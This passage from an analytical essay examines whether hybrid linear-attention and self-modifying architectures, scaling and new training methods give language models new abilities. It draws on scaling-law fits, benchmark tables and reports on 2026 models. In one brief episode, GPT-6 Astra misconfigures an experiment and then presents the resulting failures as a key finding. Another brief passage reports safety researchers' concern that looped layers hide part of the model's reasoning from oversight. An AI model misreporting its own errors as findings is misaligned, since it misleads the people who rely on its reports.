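Here $g_t$ sets how much of the memory $S$ is kept at each step. Apart from this decay, the update multiplies the value stored under the current key by $1-2\beta_t$. Because $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1, this factor can be negative, so the update can flip the stored value's sign. The original DeltaNet could not do this.

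Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet and the hybrid at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights, with five amounts of text for each. They used the same data and optimizer settings throughout, and fitted

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

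The exponents were statistically indistinguishable. With both fixed at 0.22, $B$ was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, while $A$ and $E$ did not clearly differ. The hybrid therefore needs $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}$, or about 1.8, times less text to bring the last term down to the same value. This saving is useful, but the factor stays the same as scale increases.

Merrill and colleagues also project that the saving in text will grow from 1.3 times at 1 billion weights to 1.9 times at 70 billion. This growth seems to depend on small differences between exponents that the data can't confirm. They project a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer at $10^{22}$ operations of training compute, but the margin of error on the difference includes zero.

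Another set of their results supports the opposite conclusion. The table shows the average bits each design needed per byte of text in tests of mathematics, code and question answering (lower is better). Mamba 2 is a state-space model whose memory fades at a rate computed from the input.

| Design | 60 million weights | 190 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.950 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
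| Mamba 2 | 1.146 | 0.941 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Mamba 2 hybrid | 1.130 | 0.921 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.895 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.891 | 0.717 | 0.669 |

As the models grew, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's lead over the transformer shrank from 6.8% to 1.9%, and the pure Gated DeltaNet's from 6.5% to 0.7%. Mamba 2 went from slightly ahead of the transformer to 5% behind. The designs in each column have somewhat different numbers of weights, so small gaps may mean little, but someone who had tested Mamba 2 only at the smallest size would have wrongly chosen it over the transformer.

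The hybrid kept its lead at 7 billion weights. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid on about six trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a largely similar transformer. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same score on MMLU with 49% fewer. On tests with texts of 64,000 tokens, they report a gain of 14.1 points, but more than half of it came from a different way of handling word positions. When both models used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9% and the transformer 70.9%.

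Further training reversed part of the hybrid's advantage. After both models were post-trained with the transformer's recipe, the hybrid still led on MMLU, 73.6% to 69.1%, but it scored only 10.2% on a 2025 mathematics contest, compared with the transformer's 20.4%. Merrill and colleagues expect a recipe better adapted to the hybrid to help. Until someone shows that, the lower loss is weak evidence that hybrids reason better.

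### Other comparisons of hybrids

Studies by teams that were building hybrids are more favourable. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) report that their hybrid beats full attention on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning. Hybrids also consistently outperform pure softmax attention in the scaling curves in *Every Attention Matters* (2025), and a design with only one softmax layer in eight did well at high compute budgets. For image models, *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that linear and softmax attention follow similar power laws, which again suggests a similar exponent.

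*Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) reports a less favourable result from comparing Gated DeltaNet and softmax attention in small networks of different widths. At a width of 128 numbers per token, Gated DeltaNet's perplexity was 2.79 points lower. Its lead fell to 2.55 at a width of 256 and 1.12 at 512, and at 1,024 softmax attention was ahead by 0.10. The paper attributes this to DeltaNet's built-in biases helping most when attention is short of capacity. Larger models have more capacity, so Gated DeltaNet could lose its lead in them too, though widening a small network is not the same as scaling up the whole model and its data.

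### Why the exponent might not move

Merrill and colleagues offer a theory of why a better design would lower $B$ but leave the exponent unchanged. They treat language modelling as a huge number of separate tasks, some common and some rare. A model learns a task once it has seen enough examples, and the loss falls smoothly because each new task is a little rarer than the last. The exponent is determined by how quickly the tasks get rarer, which depends on the text and not on the network.

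Suppose a transformer needs ten times as many examples to learn 10% of tasks as it needs for the rest. With an exponent of 0.22, its $B$ is 0.9 + 0.1 × 10<sup>0.22</sup>, or about 1.07 times what it would be if every task were easy. Its data term would therefore be about 7% larger than that of a network without this weakness, whether both trained on a billion tokens or a trillion.

Some tasks suit hybrids better. Suppose people swap rooms and a model has to say what is in Ana's final room. It must track the swaps, which suits recurrence, and look up the room's contents, which suits attention. In a similar test with short programs, the transformer and the pure Gated DeltaNet both got worse as the programs got longer, while the hybrid stayed almost perfect. Without the ability to flip signs, the hybrid fell to 57% on the longest programs.

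But removing that ability hardly changed how well hybrids predicted ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, and that something else, such as more stable training, may explain part of the hybrids' lead.

A change of architecture can raise a scaling exponent in other fields. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that a partly local form of attention multiplied the exponent for training compute by 1.39. If the new design's compute grew a thousandfold, the old one's would have to grow about 15,000-fold for the same improvement. Recommendation systems process long records of what people have clicked on, so the gain may come mostly from reducing the compute needed for long inputs. It also came from modifying attention rather than replacing it.

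### Hybrids in use

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* describes it as a hybrid that combines Gated DeltaNet with a sparse mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward networks. The largest version in that release has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion per token. According to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, 45 of that version's 60 layers use Gated DeltaNet and 15 use full attention.

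Kimi K3 is seven times as large. It is built on Kimi Delta Attention, the variant of Gated DeltaNet from the "Kimi Linear" paper, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). arxiviq's summary, *Kimi K3*, gives the same ratio of three linear layers to one attention layer, and says the model uses 104 billion weights per token and has a context of one million tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their leading models to show whether any of them are hybrids.

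The clearest gain is in memory. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues calculate that one common kind of attention layer stores 128 megabytes of keys and values, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 megabyte. A 32-layer transformer would need about 4.1 gigabytes for each text, while a hybrid that uses attention in only eight of those layers would need about 1.05 gigabytes. The same hardware can serve more users or process longer texts with the hybrid.

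Hybrids are also faster on long texts. According to aicatnews' summary of the *Kimi Linear* paper, they can generate text up to six times as fast with a million tokens in context. On short texts they can be slower. *dQwen3.5* (2026) reports this from a comparison of models based on Qwen3.5 with models that use full attention throughout.

It's harder to show that the hybrid design made the large models more capable. Alibaba presents efficiency as a key focus of Qwen3.5, and says the model matches Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion weights, at a much lower cost. The mixture of experts and better training may account for much of this. Moonshot said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but it credited the combination of the new attention, other changes to the network and better data. Even if the architecture accounted for the whole gain, a factor of 2.5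 at one size could be a constant lead that doesn't grow with the model.

An earlier hybrid from Alibaba, Qwen3-Next, had done worse than a smaller Qwen transformer, though it was trained on less than half as much text. The newsletter The Kaitchup calls Qwen3.5 the "clear empirical answer" that Gated DeltaNet scales well. Qwen3.5 shows that hybrids can work at this size, but to show that they keep their advantage, Alibaba would have had to train a transformer of the same size on the same data, which would be very expensive.

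Qwen3.5 had already used a form of fast weights for three months when Hinton said in May 2026 that present models lack them. But the companies adopted the delta rule largely to process long contexts more efficiently, and did not give the models control over lasting learning.

### What Hope's designers expect

Behrouz and colleagues write in Nested Learning that recurrent networks with a matrix memory "are not expected to outperform softmax attention" as models and data grow, if both solve a similar matching problem. They reason that softmax attention is a perfect memory, while a matrix has to compress the past.

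According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each memory in K3's linear layers is a 128-by-128 matrix. It can keep at most 128 keys fully separate, but a full context contains a million tokens. The pure Gated DeltaNet's shrinking lead is consistent with this limit, as is its trouble with longer texts in the comparison by Tandon and colleagues. Hybrids avoid the problem by keeping some attention.

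Behrouz and colleagues think the way to beat transformers is to address their other limits, such as fixed key and value matrices. In a transformer's first layer, the word "bank" gets the same key in a text about rivers as in one about loans, apart from any difference due to its position. A self-modifying network could adapt the key to the text.

Later layers of a transformer can already use the surrounding words, which complicates this argument. Behrouz and colleagues admit that the problem may fade with depth, though they don't think designers should rely on that. Large transformers are usually deeper, so this advantage of self-modification could shrink with scale. Hope's lead in loss was about 8% at both sizes they tested, 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, but those sizes are too close together to show much of a trend.

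### Why there are no large self-modifying models

Nobody appears to have released a self-modifying network anywhere near the size of Qwen3.5. Companies may have tried such networks privately and found that the advantage fades, or nobody may have tested the alternatives properly because hardware, software and money all favour transformers.

Public evidence can't rule out either explanation, because the tests so far are small. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb. The largest Hope model therefore took about $8\times10^{20}$ operations to train, roughly 330 times fewer than Olmo Hybrid, which is itself small by commercial standards.

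There is good evidence that unfamiliar designs meet practical obstacles. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5, describes training runs that crashed because of the special kernel (a small program that runs one operation efficiently on a graphics processor) that Gated DeltaNet needs. It concludes that the design that made Qwen3.5 efficient to use also "made training hard".

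Merrill and colleagues found that Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless they switched off a standard software optimization, probably because rounding errors built up in the recurrent memory. With the optimization off, the hybrid generated text at 50% to 90% of the transformer's speed, although it would otherwise usually have been faster. They later found that storing the memory at higher precision also restored the scores.

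Self-modifying networks are probably harder still to run efficiently, even if they process text in chunks as Hope does. A company would have to pay for new kernels, new serving software and a new post-training recipe before it knew whether the design worked at scale.

Companies will pay such costs when they expect a clear saving, as they did for hybrids. Moonshot wrote its own kernels for Kimi Delta Attention, and K3 came out only nine months after the "Kimi Linear" paper. Alibaba tried Gated DeltaNet in a model with 80 billion weights before using it in one with 397 billion. So hardware and money explain a delay in large-scale trials of self-modifying networks better than they would explain a permanent absence. If self-modifying networks still had no such trial several years from now, while other new designs kept getting them, it would seem more likely that their advantage fades in large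 models.

Researchers could test this directly by training Hope and an equally well-tuned transformer at, say, 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion weights with equal compute. They should measure lasting learning as well as loss, because a network built to learn during use could be much better at it than a transformer even if its loss curve is ordinary.

### The wrong training objective?

Fast-weight networks may also do worse than they could because developers train them like transformers. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that next-token training always gives the model the correct preceding text and scores only the next token. So it doesn't test whether the memory is still useful after the model has written several tokens of its own, and any mistakes in those tokens also change the memory. In the paper's test, fast-weight models drifted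 further from the correct continuation than transformers did.

Their method, ReFINE, splits a text into chunks and picks one position in each, favouring places where the model is uncertain. From each position, the model writes a few tokens, with five working best. The reward compares the model's internal vectors for its own tokens with those for the real ones:

$$R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(h^{\text{model}}_{j},\,h^{\text{text}}_{j}\big)$$

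Here $k$ is the number of tokens, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If the text is "the shop shut early" and the model generates "the store closed early", it can still get a high reward. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on this reward, alongside the usual next-token loss to limit forgetting.

Hwang and colleagues applied this to two trained models, using 200 million tokens of text. The table shows average scores on twelve kinds of long-text task.

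| Further training | LaCT, 760 million weights | DeltaNet, 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Next-token prediction | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| ReFINE | 16.9 | 17.0 |

ReFINE also improved next-token prediction more than training directly on it did, so the usual objective seems to leave some of these networks' ability unused. But a better objective can't remove the limit on how much a fixed-size memory can hold, and the scores are still low. Even after ReFINE, DeltaNet found the right item among several keys only 8.8% of the time in texts of 16,000 tokens.

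The comparison used the same text for both methods but not the same compute, since generating continuations takes extra computation. The main experiments also don't apply ReFINE to a transformer. If a transformer improved just as much, the objective would be limiting language models in general, and fixing it would not help fast-weight models catch up with transformers.

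## Has scaling produced new kinds of ability?

The scaling curves for transformers and hybrids measure loss, which can fall smoothly even when a model's abilities change abruptly. Supporters of scaling believe that bigger training runs have already given models new kinds of ability, while many critics see only higher scores on the old kinds. If scaling keeps producing abilities that nobody designed, getting better at a job over months might be one of the next. If it only improves existing abilities, researchers will probably have to design that ability themselves.

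### What would count as a leap

A qualitative leap is the appearance of a new kind of ability rather than a higher score on an old one. To test such a claim, researchers have to name a family of tasks in advance, show that earlier models failed at it while a later one succeeds, and then rule out more ordinary explanations.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, lists several ways that testing can make a model seem to have gained a new ability. If a benchmark records only whether the model's underlying score passes a threshold, steady progress can look like a sudden jump. Averaging easy and hard questions together can also create a jump, and the examples in a prompt may account for part of the apparent ability. Researchers can address these problems by using graded scores, separating the questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing the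 examples, and looking inside the network for progress that came before the jump.

Comparisons between released models also need to account for effort, such as the number of tries each model gets. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its tries will solve it at least once in 100 tries about 87% of the time. If a program can pick out the right answer from those tries, the model already had the ability in a weak form. Differences in the surrounding software matter too. Changing that software alone nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

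Bakshi adds that even a real leap on a benchmark wouldn't show that a model meets the requirements of general intelligence, because benchmarks cover only some of them. Bakshi is also more specific than most people on either side of the debate, making five predictions, each with a family of benchmarks and a result that would refute it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called the abilities that appeared in the larger models emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples among them. These jumps in performance looked like evidence that size alone creates new kinds of ability.

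Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring had created many of the jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its accuracy is $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting one token right (%) | 50 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right (%) | 0.1 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 34.9 | 59.9 | 90.4 |

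The first row rises steadily, while the second stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that they accepted some real discontinuities could exist, and it reports discontinuous behaviour in small networks.

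Their reply shows that someone who had tracked $p$ could have predicted many of the jumps, but not that the jumps were unimportant. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a proof with one false step is invalid. An all-or-nothing score is right for tasks like these, but a jump in that score is poor evidence that anything new has happened inside the network.

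*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have found sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and in a network's internal representations. But these transitions happen during single training runs, so they show that a network can learn a skill suddenly, not that a large network can learn a skill that a small one never could.

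*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the point at which an ability appears also varies randomly with a network's starting weights and with the training step, and that altering a few attention heads could bring an ability out early. If 30% of training runs at one size acquire a skill and 70% do at the next size up, a company that trains one model at each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success. That would look like a leap in ability, even though only the odds of acquiring the skill had changed.

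The same paper cites the hypothesis that a network learns thousands of small skills, each of them suddenly. The total loss would still fall smoothly, because no single skill affects it much. Merrill and colleagues explained scaling exponents in a similar way. If the hypothesis is right, we can't tell from a smooth loss curve whether models have gained new abilities.

### Size against reasoning in 2025

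OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025 came close to a public test of the effect of size. Andrej Karpathy said it used roughly ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4 and found it a little better at everything. OpenAI's announcement compared it with the older GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a far cheaper and presumably much smaller model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

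| Test (% correct) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| MMMLU, general knowledge in many languages | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |

Under the scaling law for GPT-3, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 10%, so there was little reason to expect a dramatic improvement. Size still helped on every test, but training to reason helped much more in mathematics and programming, and not at all with general knowledge. The three models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effects of size and reasoning training. Even so, the biggest documented jump of that period came from a new way of training and using a language model, with no announced change of architecture. Supporters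 of scaling can count it as a success because developers have scaled up reinforcement learning too, though critics can reply that someone first had to come up with the new method.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. 76% of the respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey is a fair record of opinion at the time, but it is weaker evidence now because the respondents hadn't seen any of the results of 2026. The phrase "current approaches" also leaves it unclear whether they doubted the transformer, pre-training, or the whole set of methods.

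### Open problems in mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a remark quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

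OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so almost all experts think no fast method can do it. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof uses a completely new construction.

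On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson also reported. The problem concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For a matrix with 20 rows and columns, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. A well-known shortcut gets the determinant in a few thousand operations. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

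No one had solved these problems before, so the answers couldn't have been in the models' training data. Moshkovitz's remark also casts doubt, at least in mathematics, on the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that a system trained on human concepts can only recombine them.

Solving open problems is a different kind of ability from solving olympiad problems, but it's less clear that models gained it suddenly, because they improved in several steps. In 2025, models reached gold-medal standard on olympiad problems, which people had already solved. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. In September, GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The bound had been 246 for more than a decade before Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240.

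Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A proof checker can verify every step exactly, which provides a reliable reward in training and lets a model discard thousands of failed attempts in use. To test whether extra effort explains the results, researchers could give older models the same guidance and number of attempts at these problems. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Three ARC benchmarks, one jump

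Answers to the ARC-AGI puzzles can't be looked up either, and the record of scores on them is longer. These scores come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, except Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which ARC Prize measured with its standard software.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
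| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 |

Earlier models had nearly completed the first two benchmarks, and Astra only finished them. Still, scores on ARC-AGI-2 had risen very fast. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best verified commercial model, at 37.6%. A separate system that had Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers reached 54%, at a cost of $30 per puzzle. Scores in the yearly contest rose just as much. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on the private puzzles went from 24.03% to 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. All the winning systems are open source and run offline, so such scores no longer require access to a leading company's model.

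Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks more like a leap. According to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026), every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Six months later Astra scored 62.7%, and ARC Prize called the result "a noticeable step-function change". Many reports made the jump look bigger by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, those scores come from different software, and the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

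The scoring might explain part of the jump, because a model loses points for using more actions than people do. OpenAI estimates that even the average human tester would score only 48%. But ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. That pattern suggests a change in understanding rather than a gradual gain in efficiency.

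But the ability wasn't entirely new. Sol had done far better once the software preserved its reasoning, and Opus 5 had already partly succeeded. Astra seems to do reliably what earlier models could do some of the time.

If Astra had gained a broad new ability, it should also have pulled ahead elsewhere, but it did so only on some tests. By OpenAI's figures, scores rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on a test of scientific computing, but only from 72.7% to 74.1% on one of software engineering. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many kinds of task, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, finds the same unevenness in Epoch AI's index, where Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

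### Ordinary work that models still fail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has also tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

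*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how such work went wrong in the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but still drew a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

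The result "none on any task" is less damning than it sounds, because Epoch removes a task from the test once a model can do it. It had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so the remaining tasks are ones that models still fail. The pass mark is also strict, since an output has to meet every requirement. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

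The kind of failure matters more than the number of failures. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't lack reasoning power, but mistaking its own error for a discovery shows bad judgement. Lean would have caught an equivalent mistake in a proof immediately, whereas nothing in Epoch's task did. Models may lack some general ability to monitor and correct themselves, as critics of the architecture suspect, or training may have concentrated on work with checkable answers. The second explanation fits slightly better with Hong and colleagues' finding that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgement.

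A card game tests learning from experience more directly. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all predate Astra, play Earthborne Rangers ten times in a row and keep their own notes. They improved little with practice. A guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, while an expert achieves about 20. If Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 reflects a general ability to learn unfamiliar systems, Astra should do much better at this game.

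### What produced the gains?

If 2026 brought at least one leap in ability, it could have come from larger models, new training methods, longer reasoning, better software or an undisclosed change of architecture. ARC Prize's results for Astra can be used to separate two of these causes.

| Reasoning setting | Standard software (%) | OpenAI's software (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
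| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Longer reasoning usually helps Astra a lot with the standard software, which keeps only the notes Astra writes, but it hardly matters with OpenAI's software, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Astra with no extra reasoning and OpenAI's software beats Astra with maximum reasoning and the standard software by 34 points. But Astra also outscored Sol by 55 points when both used the standard software, and that difference must come largely from the model.

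In its announcement of the model, OpenAI attributes the gain to training but gives neither the number of weights nor the amount of data. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, reports that NVIDIA's chief executive mentioned that about 100,000 NVIDIA processors were used for the training. Without the number used to train Sol, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of the gain came from size.

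The architecture may have changed too. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra repeats some of its layers, as looped models do. Raschka considers this report unconfirmed but very likely true. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) describes how safety researchers objected because the model produces no text between passes, so people can't read that part of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and promised details later.

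Pachocki has also said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even a difference of that size could matter for problems with many dependent steps. If a network combines room swaps in pairs, each extra round doubles the number of swaps it can handle, so in principle a network twice as deep can follow a far longer chain.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Astra gained an ability of this sort. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, estimates the length of task, measured by the time people need, that a model can complete half the time without writing out any reasoning. From data up to April 2026, its writers had expected this figure to pass 7 minutes by 2028. They put Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with clear gains on tasks that need several steps in sequence. Looping should improve performance on exactly these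 tasks, but better training could too. The estimate is also rough because Astra solved so many of the test's tasks.

Raschka thinks that better training recipes and data explain most of Astra's success. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3-mini makes this plausible, but it is still an informed guess. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka's explanation is a reason to be cautious about such savings. A model that runs 22 blocks twice stores about half as many block weights as a model with 44 different blocks, but does about the same amount of computation.

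OpenAI could settle the question by training a version of Astra without loops, using the same data, compute and reinforcement learning, and publishing both sets of scores. If the looped version were much better, the result would favour researchers who want more reasoning inside the network. It would offer little support to those who want a network to direct its own learning, because a looped transformer's weights stay fixed during use, as they do in other transformers.

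### Bigger brains or different brains?

Both sides appeal to evolution, the only other record of intelligence increasing. In *Beyond scaling*, Werbos and Wack (2026) argue that vertebrate intelligence has four levels and that no lineage moved up "by adding more of the same". In 1974, Werbos worked out backpropagation, the method that calculates gradients in neural networks.

According to the paper, rodents learn only from their own experience. Primates can also learn by watching, helped by neurons that respond both when they perform an action and when they see another animal perform it. Humans can act out past experience for others, which led to language. Whales and dolphins have a differently layered cortex. The paper's best behavioural evidence is an older series of experiments by M. E. Bitterman, in which an animal learned which of two choices was correct and the experimenter then repeatedly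 switched them. Rats adapted faster with each reversal, in effect learning how to learn the task, but fish never did, however long they trained.

In every one of ten mammal species studied except humans, larger neurons compensate for their size by having more ion channels, the pores that carry electrical signals. Human neurons have fewer channels than this pattern predicts, and Werbos and Wack suggest that the energy saved may support more long-distance connections.

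The opposite view is based on cell counts. In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, roughly the number expected in a primate brain of that size, and called the human brain "an isometrically scaled-up primate brain". The two findings are compatible because a brain can have the expected number of neurons and still have unusual ones, which may or may not have made people cleverer.

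Werbos and Wack's argument is weak as a guide to AI. They rank architectures but decline to rank mental abilities, so their hierarchy can't show that a new ability needs a new architecture. They say that most current AI copies the rodent level, at which animals can't learn from others, yet language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. They also note that human brains have changed little in 200,000 years, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. Much of what people can now do, including mathematics, therefore came from better teaching and accumulated knowledge with the same architecture. That is closer to what supporters of scaling expect from better training data, although architecture still seems to set limits, since teaching has never enabled a chimpanzee to prove theorems.

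The paper's figures on wiring are more useful. As the number of neurons rises, white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, grows much faster in rodents than in primates, with exponents of about 2.01 and 1.08. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons would need about 100 times as much white matter, while a primate brain would need only about 12 times as much. If those figures are right, a change in layout made large primate brains practical, much as hybrid models make long contexts practical by replacing most of their attention layers.
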